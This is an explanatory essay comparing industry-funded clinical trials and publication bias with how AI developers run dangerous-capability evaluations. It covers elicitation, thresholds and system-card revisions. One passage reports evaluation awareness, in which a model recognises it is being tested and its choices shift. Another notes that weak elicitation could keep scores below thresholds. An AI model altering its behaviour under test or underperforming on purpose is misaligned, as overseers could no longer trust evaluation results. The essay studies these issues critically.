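# Sponsor-funded clinical trials, publication bias and trial registration as precedents for AI evaluation

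## Who runs a drug trial, who runs an AI test, and the terms for both

A clinical trial tests a medical treatment on people, usually by comparing a group that receives it with a group that receives a placebo (a dummy treatment) or an existing drug. Regulators such as the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and the European Medicines Agency rely on these trials when they decide whether a company may sell a drug. The sponsor of a trial is the company or institution that initiates, manages and usually pays for it. For most new drugs, the sponsor is the company that hopes to sell them.

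A dangerous capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do something that could cause severe harm, such as carry out a serious cyberattack or help someone make a biological weapon. As with drugs, the product's owner does most of the testing: the developer, the company that trains the model, runs or commissions the tests that inform how it releases the model. This arrangement can affect the evidence, and company-funded drug trials tend to favour the company's product. Medicine has had decades to study such effects and build safeguards, while AI developers have had a few years.

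### A drug trial up to the database lock

A company that wants to test whether a new tablet prevents heart attacks begins with a protocol, the written plan of what the trial will do, to whom, and what it will measure. The common rules are in the good clinical practice guideline from the International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), where regulators and the drug industry agree on technical standards. Under these rules the company, called the sponsor, designs the trial and selects the investigators, the doctors who will run it at each hospital. The sponsor may transfer any or all of its work to a hired firm, usually a contract research organisation, but it remains ultimately responsible. An ethics committee must approve the protocol before the trial starts, and the sponsor must also apply to the regulator for permission where the law requires it.

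The protocol names a primary outcome, the one measurement by which the trial succeeds or fails. Suppose this is a heart attack within two years, and the final figures show little difference in heart attacks, but fewer patients on the tablet went to hospital with chest pain. A sponsor that could still rewrite the protocol might claim that hospital visits had been its main interest all along. Reporting a different main outcome without saying so is called outcome switching. Public trial registers guard against it by holding a dated copy of the plan, outside the sponsor's control, that anyone can read.

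Statisticians working for the sponsor or its hired firm then write the statistical analysis plan before they see any results. The plan fixes how they will analyse the data. ICH asks the sponsor to define in advance which patients an analysis may leave out. For example, forty patients might stop taking the tablet because it made them dizzy, and several of them might later have heart attacks. The statisticians could reasonably count these patients because they were meant to take the tablet, or leave them out because they hardly took it. It is hard to make that choice fairly after seeing the result each option gives.

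In random allocation, a chance procedure, normally a computer-generated list, assigns each patient to the tablet or the placebo, so that the two groups differ at the start only by luck. The investigators must follow the list. If they could see the next assignment, they might steer the frailest patients into one group, and the comparison would be biased before treatment began.

Blinding means that patients, doctors or assessors do not know who received which treatment. The sponsor makes the tablet and the placebo look alike, labels them by code and, as far as the design allows, also keeps its own staff from knowing who received which. An investigator may break the code for a patient in an emergency, but must document and explain doing so. Blinding matters most when the outcome requires judgement, such as when a doctor must decide whether chest pain and an ambiguous blood test amount to a heart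 attack.

During the trial, the investigators enter the data and the sponsor manages them. ICH tells sponsors not to hold exclusive control of the data, because they could then make changes that nobody could detect. Sponsors also should not alter an investigator's entry unless they have a justification, get the investigator's agreement first and record the change. When the last results are in, data managers follow up on missing and contradictory entries. The database is then locked, after which the data may no longer change. The sponsor learns who took the tablet, a step called unblinding, only after the lock, because a data manager who already knew could query every doubtful heart attack in the tablet group and leave those in the placebo group unquestioned. ICH allows changes after unblinding only in exceptional circumstances, with the investigator's authorisation and a trace in the records.

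### Analysis, report and publication

The statisticians now compare the groups. Say that the trial had 2,000 patients, half on each treatment, and that 100 of those on placebo had a heart attack against 70 of those on the tablet. Effect size is how large the difference is: here 3 percentage points, or 3 fewer heart attacks for every 100 people treated. (The company may prefer to call it a 30% reduction, which is the same result.)

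Statistical significance is a separate measure of whether luck alone could easily have produced the gap. If the tablet did nothing, a gap at least this large, in either direction, would turn up in about 16 of every 1,000 such trials. Statisticians write this as p = 0.016, and by convention they call a result significant when p is below 0.05. A trial a tenth of the size, with 10 heart attacks against 7, has the same effect size but a p of about 0.45, so luck could easily explain the gap. Conversely, with 100,000 patients in each group, rates of 10.0% and 9.7% differ significantly, although the tablet spares only 3 people in 1,000.

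The 5% convention assumes a single comparison. If the tablet is useless and the sponsor looks at 20 unrelated outcomes, the chance that at least one comes out significant is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. A sponsor that may pick its main outcome after seeing the results will therefore usually have something to report, which is the reason to name one outcome beforehand.

The sponsor writes up the trial in a clinical study report, often thousands of pages long, and gives it to the regulator. Under the ICH rules, the report must disclose any departures from the planned analysis and any changes to the data after unblinding. The regulator's reviewers can compare the report with the protocol. At the FDA, they commonly also receive patient-level data, the separate records of each participant, and run their own analyses. They may ask for more work or refuse approval. A sponsor can still choose what to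 emphasise, but it can't easily hide a swapped primary outcome from reviewers who have both the report and the protocol.

The journal article runs to a few pages, its authors often include company employees, and the sponsor usually has a large say in whether and when it appears. Peer reviewers mostly judge the manuscript and do not work through the patient records. ICH says that sponsors should generally make results public, in line with local law, but this falls well short of requiring them to publish a faithful article. Most doctors read only the article, so a change made there can do a lot of harm with little risk of discovery.

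### A dangerous capability evaluation, from threshold to system card

When a developer releases a model, it reports the test results in a system card. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) of 1 September covers Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are one model with stricter and looser safeguards. Anthropic ran most of the evaluations itself and used outside evaluators for some. It announced the models' successors on 9 November in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

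The process starts from a capability threshold, a level of dangerous ability at which a developer has said it will add safeguards or withhold release. Developers specify these thresholds in advance in published safety frameworks, according to *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), an account of current practice by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. Anthropic has two for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with basic technical training make and use weapons capable of catastrophic damage. It reaches CB-2 if it can replace the scarce experts a well-resourced team would need to develop a new weapon of this kind. OpenAI has a "Critical" threshold for cyberattacks. According to its *Safety overview* (2026), a model reaches it by finding unknown security flaws, and ways to exploit them, across many well-protected systems without a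 person guiding each step. Developers set their own thresholds and can change them. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, shows that the company had revised two, including one for novel biological and chemical weapons.

Next the developer chooses tasks. The Frontier Model Forum describes three common approaches: comparing the model with an older one the developer already considers safe enough, testing for a skill that experts regard as the bottleneck to an attack, and having novices act out a long stretch of an attack with and without the model. The last comes closest to a clinical trial because it has a comparison group. For Mythos 5.1, Anthropic combined automated tests with red teaming, in which specialists try to get dangerous help from the model.

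Developers also drop tests. Anthropic intends to retire a test of whether models can design DNA fragments that evade screening by gene synthesis companies, because it doubts that the scores show whether the designs would work. It has stopped running its older automated tests of AI research ability because recent models had passed the best human scores on them. Both reasons seem sound, but the developer alone decides, and a developer could just as easily drop a test because its results were awkward.

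Whoever runs an AI test must also choose which version of the model to test. Developers save snapshots during training and make "helpful-only" versions without the training that leads a model to refuse harmful requests. Because a refusal can look like inability, Anthropic took several of its CB-1 scores from an earlier helpful-only snapshot. It ran the automated CB-2 tests on the final model. In its summary of findings, Anthropic gives the final snapshot as the one tested throughout, and it mentions the earlier one only in the detailed account. Anthropic also suspects that the helpful-only version was somewhat weaker at scientific reasoning, and says that this modestly lowers its confidence in the conclusions.

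Elicitation is the effort put into drawing out a model's best performance through prompts, tools, extra training or computing time. It has no close equivalent in a drug trial, where the protocol fixes the dose. In one CB-2 test, Mythos 5.1 had to study measurements of RNA sequences, predict the scores of further sequences and design new ones. It had eight attempts, each with two hours of tool use and up to one million tokens (the fragments of text that models process). In a second version, Anthropic gave it 24 hours, two million tokens and eight graded reports from an older model's attempts, and it improved on every measure. A score therefore reflects both the model and the effort put into elicitation, so a developer hoping to stay below a threshold could put in less effort.

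Scoring also leaves room for choice. The biotechnology company Dyno Therapeutics, Anthropic's partner on the RNA test, graded the outputs by the rubric it had used for 57 human participants. Anthropic had recently added two measures because they separated recent models better. In a drug trial, such a change would raise suspicion of outcome switching, but Anthropic disclosed it and kept its pass marks on the original measures. Revising a virology quiz also changed which of two Claude models scored higher. Opus 5 led Mythos 5 by 0.59 to 0.56 on the old version, and Mythos 5 led by 0.59 to 0.55 on the new one. Anthropic does not regard these differences as meaningful, and it is probably right. The reversal suggests that a gap of a few hundredths is weak evidence that one model is better than another.

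Blinding is difficult in AI tests because a model, unlike a drug, may recognise that it is being tested. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) cites Anthropic's finding that such awareness influenced a choice by Mythos 5.2 in 43% of transcripts, though these came from behavioural audits, not capability tests.

Drug trials and AI tests differ most in how results are compared with a threshold. Anthropic sets numerical benchmarks for individual tests. Mythos 5.1 scored 0.81 and 0.87 on two long virology tasks, where any score above 0.80 counted as notable. On the DNA test, it met all the criteria for one pathogen out of ten, although even the lower level of concern required all ten. Anthropic concluded that the model may have CB-1 capabilities and applied the matching safeguards. For CB-2, the model beat the 75th percentile of human participants on the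 RNA test and passed the benchmark on a second test, which involved predicting whether altered virus shells would assemble. But Anthropic judged that it had not crossed CB-2, mainly because red teamers found few new ideas, as well as over-optimistic plans and errors that only an expert would catch. Two chemists rated the model's help as comparable to a knowledgeable specialist's, while a third gave it 0 out of 4.

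There is therefore no primary outcome, no single number chosen in advance to settle the matter. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment, singles out the dependence on human-intensive evaluations. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) agreed with Anthropic's identical verdict on the next model, but wanted to know what higher number would have changed it. Judgement need not favour the company. OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out the Critical level for its forthcoming model Astra, and it later confirmed that the model had reached that level.

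The developer then writes the system card and publishes it with the model. Unlike a drug company, it does not need a regulator's approval before release in the United States or the European Union. It can also revise the card afterwards. Less than three weeks after releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI (2026) noted in the card's change log that it had updated some alignment evaluations and added the new results in an appendix. ICH expects roughly this kind of open log from a sponsor that departs from its plan after unblinding.

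### Counterparts

*Comparing AI Labs and Pharmaceutical Companies*, an essay by a physician who has worked on clinical trials, matches the roles in the two industries and labels many on the AI side "not a standard", including ethics committees and independent safety boards. The pairs below follow the stages described above, and several are only rough matches.

| Drug trial | AI evaluation |
|---|---|
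| Sponsor | Developer |
| Contract research organisation | Outside evaluators, for part of the testing |
| Investigators (doctors at each hospital) | Mostly the developer's own staff |
| Ethics committee | No standard counterpart |
| Regulator that approves the drug | None with a duty to approve release in the US or EU |
| Protocol | Safety framework and task descriptions |
| Primary outcome | Benchmarks for single tests; overall judgement decides |
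| Statistical analysis plan | Pass marks and scoring rules, where the developer sets them beforehand |
| Fixed dose | Elicitation effort, which varies |
| Blinding | No settled practice; the model may notice the test |
| Database lock | No standard counterpart |
| Clinical study report and journal article | System card |

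## Do company-funded trials report more favourable results?

Researchers have published hundreds of studies of industry influence on trials since the mid-1990s, according to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*. A typical study collects trials of one disease or class of drug, groups them by who funded them, and compares how often each group's results favoured the treatment. The company-funded group usually has a higher share of favourable results. It is harder to tell how much of the gap is bias, because companies may also be good at choosing drugs that work.

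### Counts of favourable results

Lexchin, Bero and colleagues (2003) reviewed 30 studies of this question in *Pharmaceutical industry sponsorship and research outcome and quality*. One study covered randomised drug trials published in five major medical journals between 1992 and 1994. Outcomes were positive in 181 of the 209 trials with industry funding (87%) and 62 of the 96 without it (65%). Across 18 comparisons of this sort, the team calculated a combined odds ratio of 4.05 (95% confidence interval 2.98 to 5.51). A confidence interval is the range of values that fit the data reasonably well. If the interval for a ratio includes 1, the data show no clear difference.

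An odds ratio compares odds, the number of favourable results divided by the number of unfavourable ones, so a ratio of 4 does not mean that company-funded trials were four times as likely to succeed. In the five journals, trials with industry funding had 181 favourable results and 28 unfavourable ones, against 62 and 34 for trials without it. That gives an odds ratio of about 3.5, but the share of favourable results was only about a third higher with industry funding (87% against 65%). The finding also calls for caution because seven of the 18 comparisons concerned studies of cost-effectiveness, in which the analyst has more assumptions to choose than in a trial. In addition, the team found 17 of its 30 studies through personal files, outside experts and reference lists, which may turn up striking results more readily than dull ones.

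*Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (2017), by Andreas Lundh and colleagues, is a much larger review, covering 75 papers on drugs and medical devices. It was published by Cochrane, an international network that assesses medical evidence. The review uses risk ratios, which directly compare the percentages of sponsored and other studies with favourable findings. Sponsored studies were 27% more likely to report favourable efficacy results (risk ratio 1.27, confidence interval 1.17 to 1.37, from 25 papers) and 34% more likely to draw favourable conclusions (1.34, interval 1.19 to 1.51, from 29 papers). If 60 of every 100 independent studies favoured the treatment, a ratio of 1.27 would mean that about 76 of every 100 sponsored studies did. Cochrane rated the evidence on results as moderate in quality and the evidence on conclusions as low. Lexchin and Bero worked on both reviews, so the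 later one is not a fully independent check on the earlier one.

The Cochrane review combined only four papers on harms and rated this evidence as very low in quality. The risk ratio was 1.37, with a confidence interval of 0.64 to 2.93. The review describes the harms results as similar, but the interval is so wide that sponsored studies could be anywhere from about a third less likely to nearly three times as likely to report favourable results on harms.

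Poor methods do not seem to explain why sponsored trials report more favourable results. Cochrane found no difference between sponsored and other studies in how researchers generated the random list, whether they could foresee the next assignment, how many patients they lost track of or whether they reported outcomes selectively. Sponsored studies did better on blinding (risk ratio 1.25, interval 1.05 to 1.50). Of the 13 studies of methods that Lexchin and colleagues had reviewed, none rated industry research worse and four rated it better. A reader who checks a sponsored trial against standard quality measures will therefore often find it well run. However, Cochrane found that the conclusions of sponsored studies agreed with their own results less often than those of other studies (risk ratio 0.83, interval 0.70 to 0.98, from six papers).

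### How an honest trial can lean towards its sponsor

Quality checklists mostly cover how the sponsor ran the trial, and much less whether the comparison was fair to the other drug. The sponsor largely determines how fair the comparison is in the protocol, when it chooses the rival treatment, the doses, the patients and the outcome to measure. It can follow that protocol faithfully and still run a trial that favours its own drug.

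A sponsor can make a favourable result more likely by choosing a weak comparator, the treatment against which the trial tests the new drug. In a set of trials on multiple myeloma, a blood cancer, 60% of industry-sponsored trials compared the new treatment with a placebo or no treatment, while 21% of publicly funded ones did. Lexchin and colleagues also describe research paid for by the company that marketed fluconazole, an antifungal drug, which was compared with amphotericin B taken by mouth, a form the body absorbs poorly.

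The best-known examples come from antipsychotics, the main drugs for schizophrenia. In *Why Olanzapine Beats Risperidone, Risperidone Beats Quetiapine, and Quetiapine Beats Olanzapine* (2006), Heres, Davis and colleagues collected 42 reports of trials that compared newer antipsychotics directly with one another. Companies had helped fund 33 of them. Two physicians read the abstracts of 30 sponsored trials, with the drug names and doses masked, and judged that 27 favoured the sponsor's drug. Eli Lilly, which sold olanzapine, had funded five comparisons with risperidone, and olanzapine won all five. Janssen, which sold risperidone, had funded four comparisons of the same two drugs, and risperidone won three, according to California Healthline's *Company-Funded Drug Trials Favor Company’s Treatments*.

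Two of the researchers then read the full reports for choices that might have helped the sponsor, and dose was the clearest example. Studies from the mid-1990s had found that risperidone worked best at 4 to 8 mg a day, and that higher doses caused more side effects with no extra benefit. Trials by risperidone's maker used 2 to 6 mg, while competitors consistently used more, and some trials allowed up to 12 mg. Olanzapine was often capped at 15 mg, although 20 mg was the most effective dose. Timing matters too, because doctors must raise the dose of some of these drugs gradually, and a short trial may end before those drugs have had their full effect. Weak elicitation in an AI test is also a kind of underdosing, but the developer does it to its own model rather than a rival's.

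The choice of patients can bias a trial without anyone noticing. Risperidone had been on sale for more than five years when several newer drugs were tested against it, so some of the patients might already have taken it without improving. Including them would lower risperidone's score but not the newer drug's. Heres and colleagues found that the reports seldom said whether the trial had excluded such patients.

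A sponsor can also choose an outcome on which it already knows its drug will do well. If the drug causes little weight gain, the sponsor can compare weight gain against a drug notorious for causing it, and the result will be true but predictable. In a non-inferiority trial, which aims to show that a drug is not much worse than a rival, the sponsor must say how much worse is acceptable. In two of the antipsychotic trials, a drug that kept just over 60% of the rival's effect would have counted as non-inferior. A doctor who read only that the drugs were equivalent might not realise the margin was so wide.

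Finally, the wording of a report can make its results look more favourable. Some reports described favourable results in detail but put unfavourable ones in a sentence at the end or left them out. One abstract described at length a side effect that was less common with the sponsor's drug, then mentioned the drug's drawbacks without stating whether those differences were significant.

None of this proves that the choices produced the results, as Heres and colleagues acknowledge. They add that most of the problems were subtle and did not look like attempts to mislead. The two people who read the full reports knew who had sponsored each trial and were looking for advantages to the sponsor, so they may have found some that did not matter. The nine trials without company funding were also weak, with between 9 and 113 patients in each group, often too few to detect a real difference.

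Olanzapine and risperidone seem to be about equally good, so small advantages can decide which one wins. A later trial, SINO, described in Psychiatric News, randomly assigned 3,067 hospital patients to one of seven antipsychotics. NEI's *Efficacy and Tolerability of Antipsychotics for Acute Schizophrenia* reported a response rate of 68% for both drugs. Cochrane's *Olanzapine versus other atypical antipsychotics for schizophrenia*, a review of 50 studies, found that olanzapine was modestly more effective but caused more weight gain.

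### Do companies simply back likely winners?

Company-funded trials may report more favourable results because companies choose more promising treatments to test. Late-stage trials are expensive, and a company will prefer to pay for one when earlier tests have gone well. A government agency may be more willing to test an old drug or a doubtful idea. If so, company-funded trials would succeed more often even if everyone ran their trials perfectly.

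Simple counts of favourable results, however many trials they cover, can't show whether the cause is bias or companies choosing to fund trials that are more likely to succeed. *Randomised trials in context* cites a study of 546 registered trials in which 85% of those with an industry sponsor had a favourable outcome, against 50% of those with a government sponsor. Either explanation could produce that gap. Lexchin and colleagues doubted that companies could choose successful trials, because the evidence suggested that researchers cannot predict results in advance. Their reasoning seems too quick, because a company only has to guess right somewhat more often than a public funder does.

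The antipsychotic trials are better evidence, because Lilly and Janssen tested the same two drugs against each other and each mostly found its own superior. They can't both have had the better drug, so drug quality can't explain both companies' results. But there were only nine trials, and they also differed in dose and patients.

In *Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy* (2024), Oostrom, an economist at Ohio State University, tested the same idea on a much larger scale. Oostrom gathered 509 published double-blind trials of antidepressants and antipsychotics and grouped them by the pair of treatments they compared. For example, Wyeth funded fourteen trials of its antidepressant Effexor against Prozac, and Effexor did better in twelve. Three other trials compared the same two drugs without Wyeth as sole funder, and Effexor did better in one. Wyeth's confidence in Effexor might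 explain why it funded so many trials, but not why the drug did worse in trials that Wyeth did not fund alone.

In trials of the antidepressant paroxetine with its maker's involvement, 47% of patients on the drug responded, against 31% on placebo, an advantage of 16 percentage points. In the trials without the maker, 25% responded on the drug and 23% on placebo, an advantage of 2 points. The 14-point difference between those advantages is the estimated effect of sponsorship for this comparison. Subtracting the placebo rate first matters because patients in one set of trials may improve more than those in another, whatever they take.

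Oostrom then used a regression across all the pairs to estimate the effect of sponsorship while holding fixed which two drugs were compared. Sponsorship raised a drug's reported efficacy by 0.17 standard deviations (a measure of spread in the results), with an interval of roughly 0.07 to 0.27. On average, a drug outperformed the placebo or the weakest drug in its trial by 0.35 standard deviations, so the effect of sponsorship was about half that size. A sponsored drug was also 28 percentage points more likely to be reported as the most effective treatment in its trial.

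Oostrom found that companies tended to fund trials of more effective drugs and to test them against weaker competitors. The simple counts therefore reflect both this selection and bias, while the 0.17 figure excludes the effect of which drug and competitor were chosen.

The effect remained when Oostrom tested two other explanations. The first is that a drug may look unusually good in the early trials that win approval, which its maker mostly funds, and then fall back to its true level. Keeping only trials published after approval reduced the effect a little, to 0.145. The second is that university researchers may run trials less well, but the effect was larger, at 0.25, among pairs of drugs for which every trial had industry funding. However, the estimate falls to 0.10 if larger trials count for more, and for antipsychotics alone it is 0.09, which is not clearly different from zero. An effect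 as large as half the typical benefit may also not carry over to other kinds of drug, because in psychiatry an observer scores the patient's condition on a scale, which leaves more room for judgement than a blood test or a count of deaths.

Oostrom attributes most of the effect to trials that never reached a journal, though the exact share depends on the assumptions. Adding the 77 unpublished trials she could find reduced the effect by 20%. Many more are probably missing, because she had results for only 23% of the 163 comparable antidepressant trials registered from 2006 to 2010. If each known unpublished trial represents four like it, the reduction is about 50%. If her whole collection is only a quarter of the trials conducted, and all the missing ones resemble the known unpublished ones, the reduction is about 90%. These are rough calculations with large margins of error, and the 90% figure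 relies on an especially strong assumption about the missing trials.

By contrast, the design features that Oostrom could measure, including dose, length and the age and severity of patients, accounted for only about 4% of the effect. This gives little support to the suspicions about dosing in the antipsychotic trials, but the margin of error runs from −38% to 45%, so design might still matter a good deal. The method also holds the comparator fixed, so it leaves out the effect of choosing a comparator, which is one of the sponsor's most useful choices. Nobody recorded other features, such as how closely doctors monitored the patients.

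### Similar trials across medicine

Another way to separate bias from companies' skill at choosing drugs is to compare trials within a meta-analysis, which pools trials of the same question. The treatments and patients are fairly similar, so that skill should matter less. The match is looser than Oostrom's, but the method can be used far beyond psychiatry. Nejstgaard, Laursen and colleagues (2023), in *Commercial funding and estimated intervention effects in randomized clinical trials*, combined eight studies of this type, covering 2,725 trials in 264 meta-analyses. They divided the odds ratio in commercially funded trials by that in the others, so a figure below 1 means a larger apparent benefit with commercial funding. The ratio was 0.95, with an interval of 0.85 to 1.06, which is no clear difference.

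The average combined two groups of studies that the team had planned to compare, and their results differed. Studies that classified trials only by who paid gave a ratio of 1.06 (0.95 to 1.17). Those based on whether the funder was in a position to influence the trial gave 0.88 (0.79 to 0.97), which suggests that such trials exaggerated the benefit by about 12%. The difference makes sense, since a company that only supplies free tablets has little chance to influence the result, but the finding rests on eight studies and the team asked for confirmation.

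A larger project, COMFIT, assembled 4,936 trials from 554 meta-analyses. *Association Between Commercial Funding and Estimated Intervention Effects in Randomized Trials*, by Nejstgaard, Clayton and colleagues, reported a ratio of 0.90 (0.84 to 0.96) in a preliminary analysis of COMFIT's largest single dataset. This points to a modest exaggeration too, but neither analysis can correct for unpublished results.

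Newer research on single fields has mixed results, and much of it is too small to be conclusive. *The Impact of Industry Funding on Randomized Controlled Trials of Biologic Therapies* (2022) found positive main results in 85% of industry-funded trials and 67% of the rest. The gap was smaller, and no longer statistically significant, once the researchers separated trials with an active comparator from those with a placebo or no treatment. The choice of comparator may therefore explain part of the gap, but only 37 of the trials had no declared industry funding, so the subgroups were small. *Industry sponsorship bias in randomized controlled trials of digital cognitive behavioral therapy* (2025) found no link between sponsorship and the size of the effect on insomnia, but it covered software rather than drugs.

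Some fields have few independent trials left for comparison. *Inadequate Reporting of Cointerventions, Other Methodological Factors, and Treatment Estimates* (2023), a study of cardiovascular trials, found no association between funding and treatment estimates (a ratio of 1.01), but 88% of its trials had industry funding. Scimex's *Industry funding common in recent influential clinical trials* reports that among 600 of the most-cited trials published after 2018, 68% had industry funding and 47% involved industry analysts. The sponsored trials in that group typically favoured the sponsor, though the researchers did not regard this as proof of bias.

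Funders' control over the data may matter more than the funding itself. *Conclusions of clinical trials assessing monoclonal antibodies and sponsored by pharmaceutical industry* (2024) examined 82 industry-sponsored trials. The results favoured the drug in 81% of trials where the funder held the data and the right to publish, compared with 63% where it did not. With so few trials, the gap could be due to chance. *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, the current guidance on reporting randomised trials, asks authors to state the funder's exact role in the design, conduct, analysis and reporting. Readers can use this to judge whether the funder helped choose the comparator or the patients.

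## How unwelcome results go missing from the published record

Oostrom traced most of the sponsorship effect to trials that never reached a journal. This is publication bias, the tendency for favourable results to be published more often than unfavourable ones. Suppose the tablet in the earlier example turns out not to prevent heart attacks. The sponsor may never publish the trial. It may switch outcomes and write up hospital visits for chest pain instead. Or it may report the heart attacks accurately on a late page but describe the tablet as promising in the abstract. In the last case every number is correct, but a doctor who reads only the abstract will probably be misled.

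To find a missing trial, researchers need a list of trials drawn up before the results came in. To find a switched outcome, they need the protocol or a register entry. To detect misleading wording, they may need only the article itself.

### Why selection misleads when every number is true

Here a drug's effect means the difference between the average scores of the drug and placebo groups, divided by the standard deviation of patients' scores. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.5 a medium one. If many identical trials tested a drug with a true effect of θ (theta), luck would push each trial's estimate above or below θ. The standard error, σ (sigma), is the typical size of that error, and it is smaller in larger trials. A trial's z value is its estimate divided by σ. A result in the drug's favour is significant at the usual 5% level if z is above 1.96, a cutoff called c below.

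If only the trials above the cutoff appear in journals, the average published effect is:

θ + σ · φ(c − θ/σ) / (1 − Φ(c − θ/σ))

Here c − θ/σ is the distance from the true effect to the cutoff, in standard errors. φ is the height of the standard bell curve at that point, and Φ is the share of the area under the curve to the left of it, so 1 − Φ(c − θ/σ) is the share of trials that clear the cutoff. The fraction is the average amount by which those trials overestimate the true effect, in standard errors, and multiplying by σ converts it to the units of the effect.

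If the true effect is 0.20 and the standard error is 0.10, which is about what 400 patients in two equal groups would give, then c − θ/σ = 1.96 − 2 = −0.04. The fraction is 0.399/0.516, or about 0.77, so the average published effect is 0.20 + 0.10 × 0.77 ≈ 0.28. This overstates the drug's benefit by nearly 40%, even though every trial was honest and every article accurate. A trial needs an estimate of at least 0.196 to be significant. 48% of the trials fall short, and their low estimates would have balanced the high ones.

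The exaggeration depends heavily on the size of the trials, as the same calculation shows for a true effect of 0.20:

| Patients per trial | Standard error | Share of trials above the cutoff | Average published effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.20 | 17% | 0.50 |
| 400 | 0.10 | 52% | 0.28 |
| 1,600 | 0.05 | 98% | 0.20 |

Even a useless drug would seem to work, because with a standard error of 0.10, the 2.5% of trials that cleared the cutoff by luck would show an average effect of 0.23. A meta-analysis of the published trials would not correct this, since including more of them would only make the wrong estimate more precise. The formula is not specific to drugs, so it also applies to AI tests if developers publish only the results on one side of a cutoff.

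### Antidepressants in the FDA's files and in journals

Researchers can measure this selection using the FDA's files. Companies must register with the agency every trial they intend to use in an application for approval, and must later report the results by the methods they fixed in advance. For *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy* (2008), Turner, Matthews and colleagues obtained the FDA's reviews of 74 trials of 12 antidepressants, with 12,564 patients. They then searched for matching journal articles and wrote to the companies where they found none.

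The FDA had judged 38 of the trials positive, and 37 of those were published. It had judged the other 36 negative or questionable. Of these, 22 were not published, 11 were published in articles that, in the team's opinion, presented them as positive, and 3 were published as negative or questionable. A doctor who read every article would have seen positive results for 48 of 51 trials (94%), while the FDA had found them in 38 of 74 (51%).

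None of the 11 recast trials had a significant result on its primary outcome. Nine of the articles omitted that result, and two gave more prominence to a more favourable one. The unpublished trials were about as large as the published ones, so small size does not explain why they were not published.

The average effect was 0.31 in the FDA's data and 0.41 in the journals, about a third higher. For individual drugs, the inflation ranged from 11% to 69%. By the FDA's figures, the published trials averaged 0.37 and the unpublished ones 0.15. Missing trials therefore account for roughly 0.06 of the 0.10 gap, and the way the articles reported the published trials accounts for the rest. The typical trial had about 150 patients, which implies a standard error of about 0.16. With a true effect of 0.31, the formula above gives a published average of 0.44 if no non-significant trials are published,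 which is close to the journals' 0.41.

Turner and colleagues excluded articles that covered several trials at once, so they probably counted a few published trials as unpublished. They also had to treat the first result in each article as its main one, because few articles named a primary outcome. Each drug still beat placebo when they pooled all its trials, but by less than the journal articles had suggested. That difference matters to a doctor weighing a modest benefit against side effects or another treatment.

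Turner, Cipriani and colleagues (2022), in a follow-up with the same title, repeated the comparison for four antidepressants that the FDA approved between 2008 and 2013. The two studies found the following:

| FDA's verdict | Trials | Published in line with the verdict | Published as positive against the verdict | Unpublished |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older drugs, positive | 38 | 37 | – | 1 |
| Older drugs, negative or questionable | 36 | 3 | 11 | 22 |
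| Newer drugs, positive | 15 | 15 | – | 0 |
| Newer drugs, not positive | 15 | 7 | 2 | 6 |

Open reporting of unfavourable trials rose from 11% for the older drugs to 47% for the newer ones. (The 11% is the follow-up's count of 4 in 37 trials, where the original paper has 3 in 36.) Published articles overstated the average effect by 0.10 for the older drugs and 0.05 for the newer ones. For the two newest drugs, levomilnacipran and vortioxetine, every article agreed with the FDA. Reporting was much worse for vilazodone. Only its two positive trials appeared in journals, and five negative trials went unpublished, so its effect was 0.28 in print compared with 0.16 in the FDA's data.

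The two recast trials, both of desvenlafaxine, show how an article can present failed trials as a success without completely hiding the failures. Each trial had failed on its own. A single article pooled them and changed the planned method of accounting for patients who dropped out, and the combined result was significant. Under the planned method, the pooled result would have been far from significant (p = 0.27). The abstract gave the favourable result, while the two failures first appeared on the fifth page of the results section.

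Better publishing may not explain the whole fall in inflation. The newer trials were about three times as large, with a median of 440 patients against 148, and selection exaggerates results less in large trials. When Turner and colleagues counted only doses that the FDA had clearly approved, the inflation disappeared, but the FDA approves the doses that did well, so this check leaves out many of the failures. They attribute much of the improvement to new rules on registering trials and reporting their results, but accept that lawsuits and bad publicity might have brought a similar improvement without them.

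### Reboxetine, where the missing trials changed the verdict

Unpublished trials of another antidepressant, reboxetine, changed the conclusion about whether it worked at all. Many European countries had approved the drug from 1997, while the United States ultimately rejected it. Germany's Institute for Quality and Efficiency in Health Care, a public body that assesses treatments, asked the manufacturer, Pfizer, for a list of all trials of the drug. Pfizer did not at first provide a complete list. The institute calculated that it had no access to data on almost two thirds of the patients, and announced in a preliminary report that it could not assess the drug. Pfizer then handed over most of the missing data.

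Eyding, Lelgemann and colleagues (2010), in *Reboxetine for acute treatment of major depression*, analysed 13 trials with 4,098 patients and found that 74% of the patient data was unpublished. Seven trials compared remission, meaning that few symptoms remained, on reboxetine and on placebo. In the only one of these published in full, 48% of patients on reboxetine reached remission, against 27% on placebo. In the six unpublished trials, 42% did so on reboxetine and 41% on placebo. The odds ratio for remission was 2.51 in the published trial but 1.17 across all seven, with a confidence interval of 0.91 to 1.51. The published trial was the only one of the 13 that the team rated as having a high risk of bias overall, because it was unclear how the researchers had allocated and blinded the patients.

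The unpublished trials also changed the comparison with standard antidepressants. The three published trials showed no clear difference in remission (odds ratio 0.98), but when the five unpublished ones were added, reboxetine did worse (0.80, interval 0.67 to 0.96). More patients also stopped taking reboxetine than placebo because of side effects, a difference the published trials had not shown. Britain's guideline on depression was based on published studies and had described reboxetine as better than placebo and as good as other antidepressants.

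Eyding and colleagues called reboxetine ineffective and potentially harmful. Calling it ineffective slightly overstates their results, because the confidence interval for remission allows a modest benefit and the drug did well in a small trial of hospital inpatients. A later and larger comparison, Cipriani, Furukawa and colleagues' *Comparative efficacy and acceptability of 21 antidepressant drugs* (2018), ranked reboxetine last for efficacy but above placebo. Whether the drug has a small benefit or none, the published evidence had made it look far better than it was.

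### Outcomes that change between protocol and article

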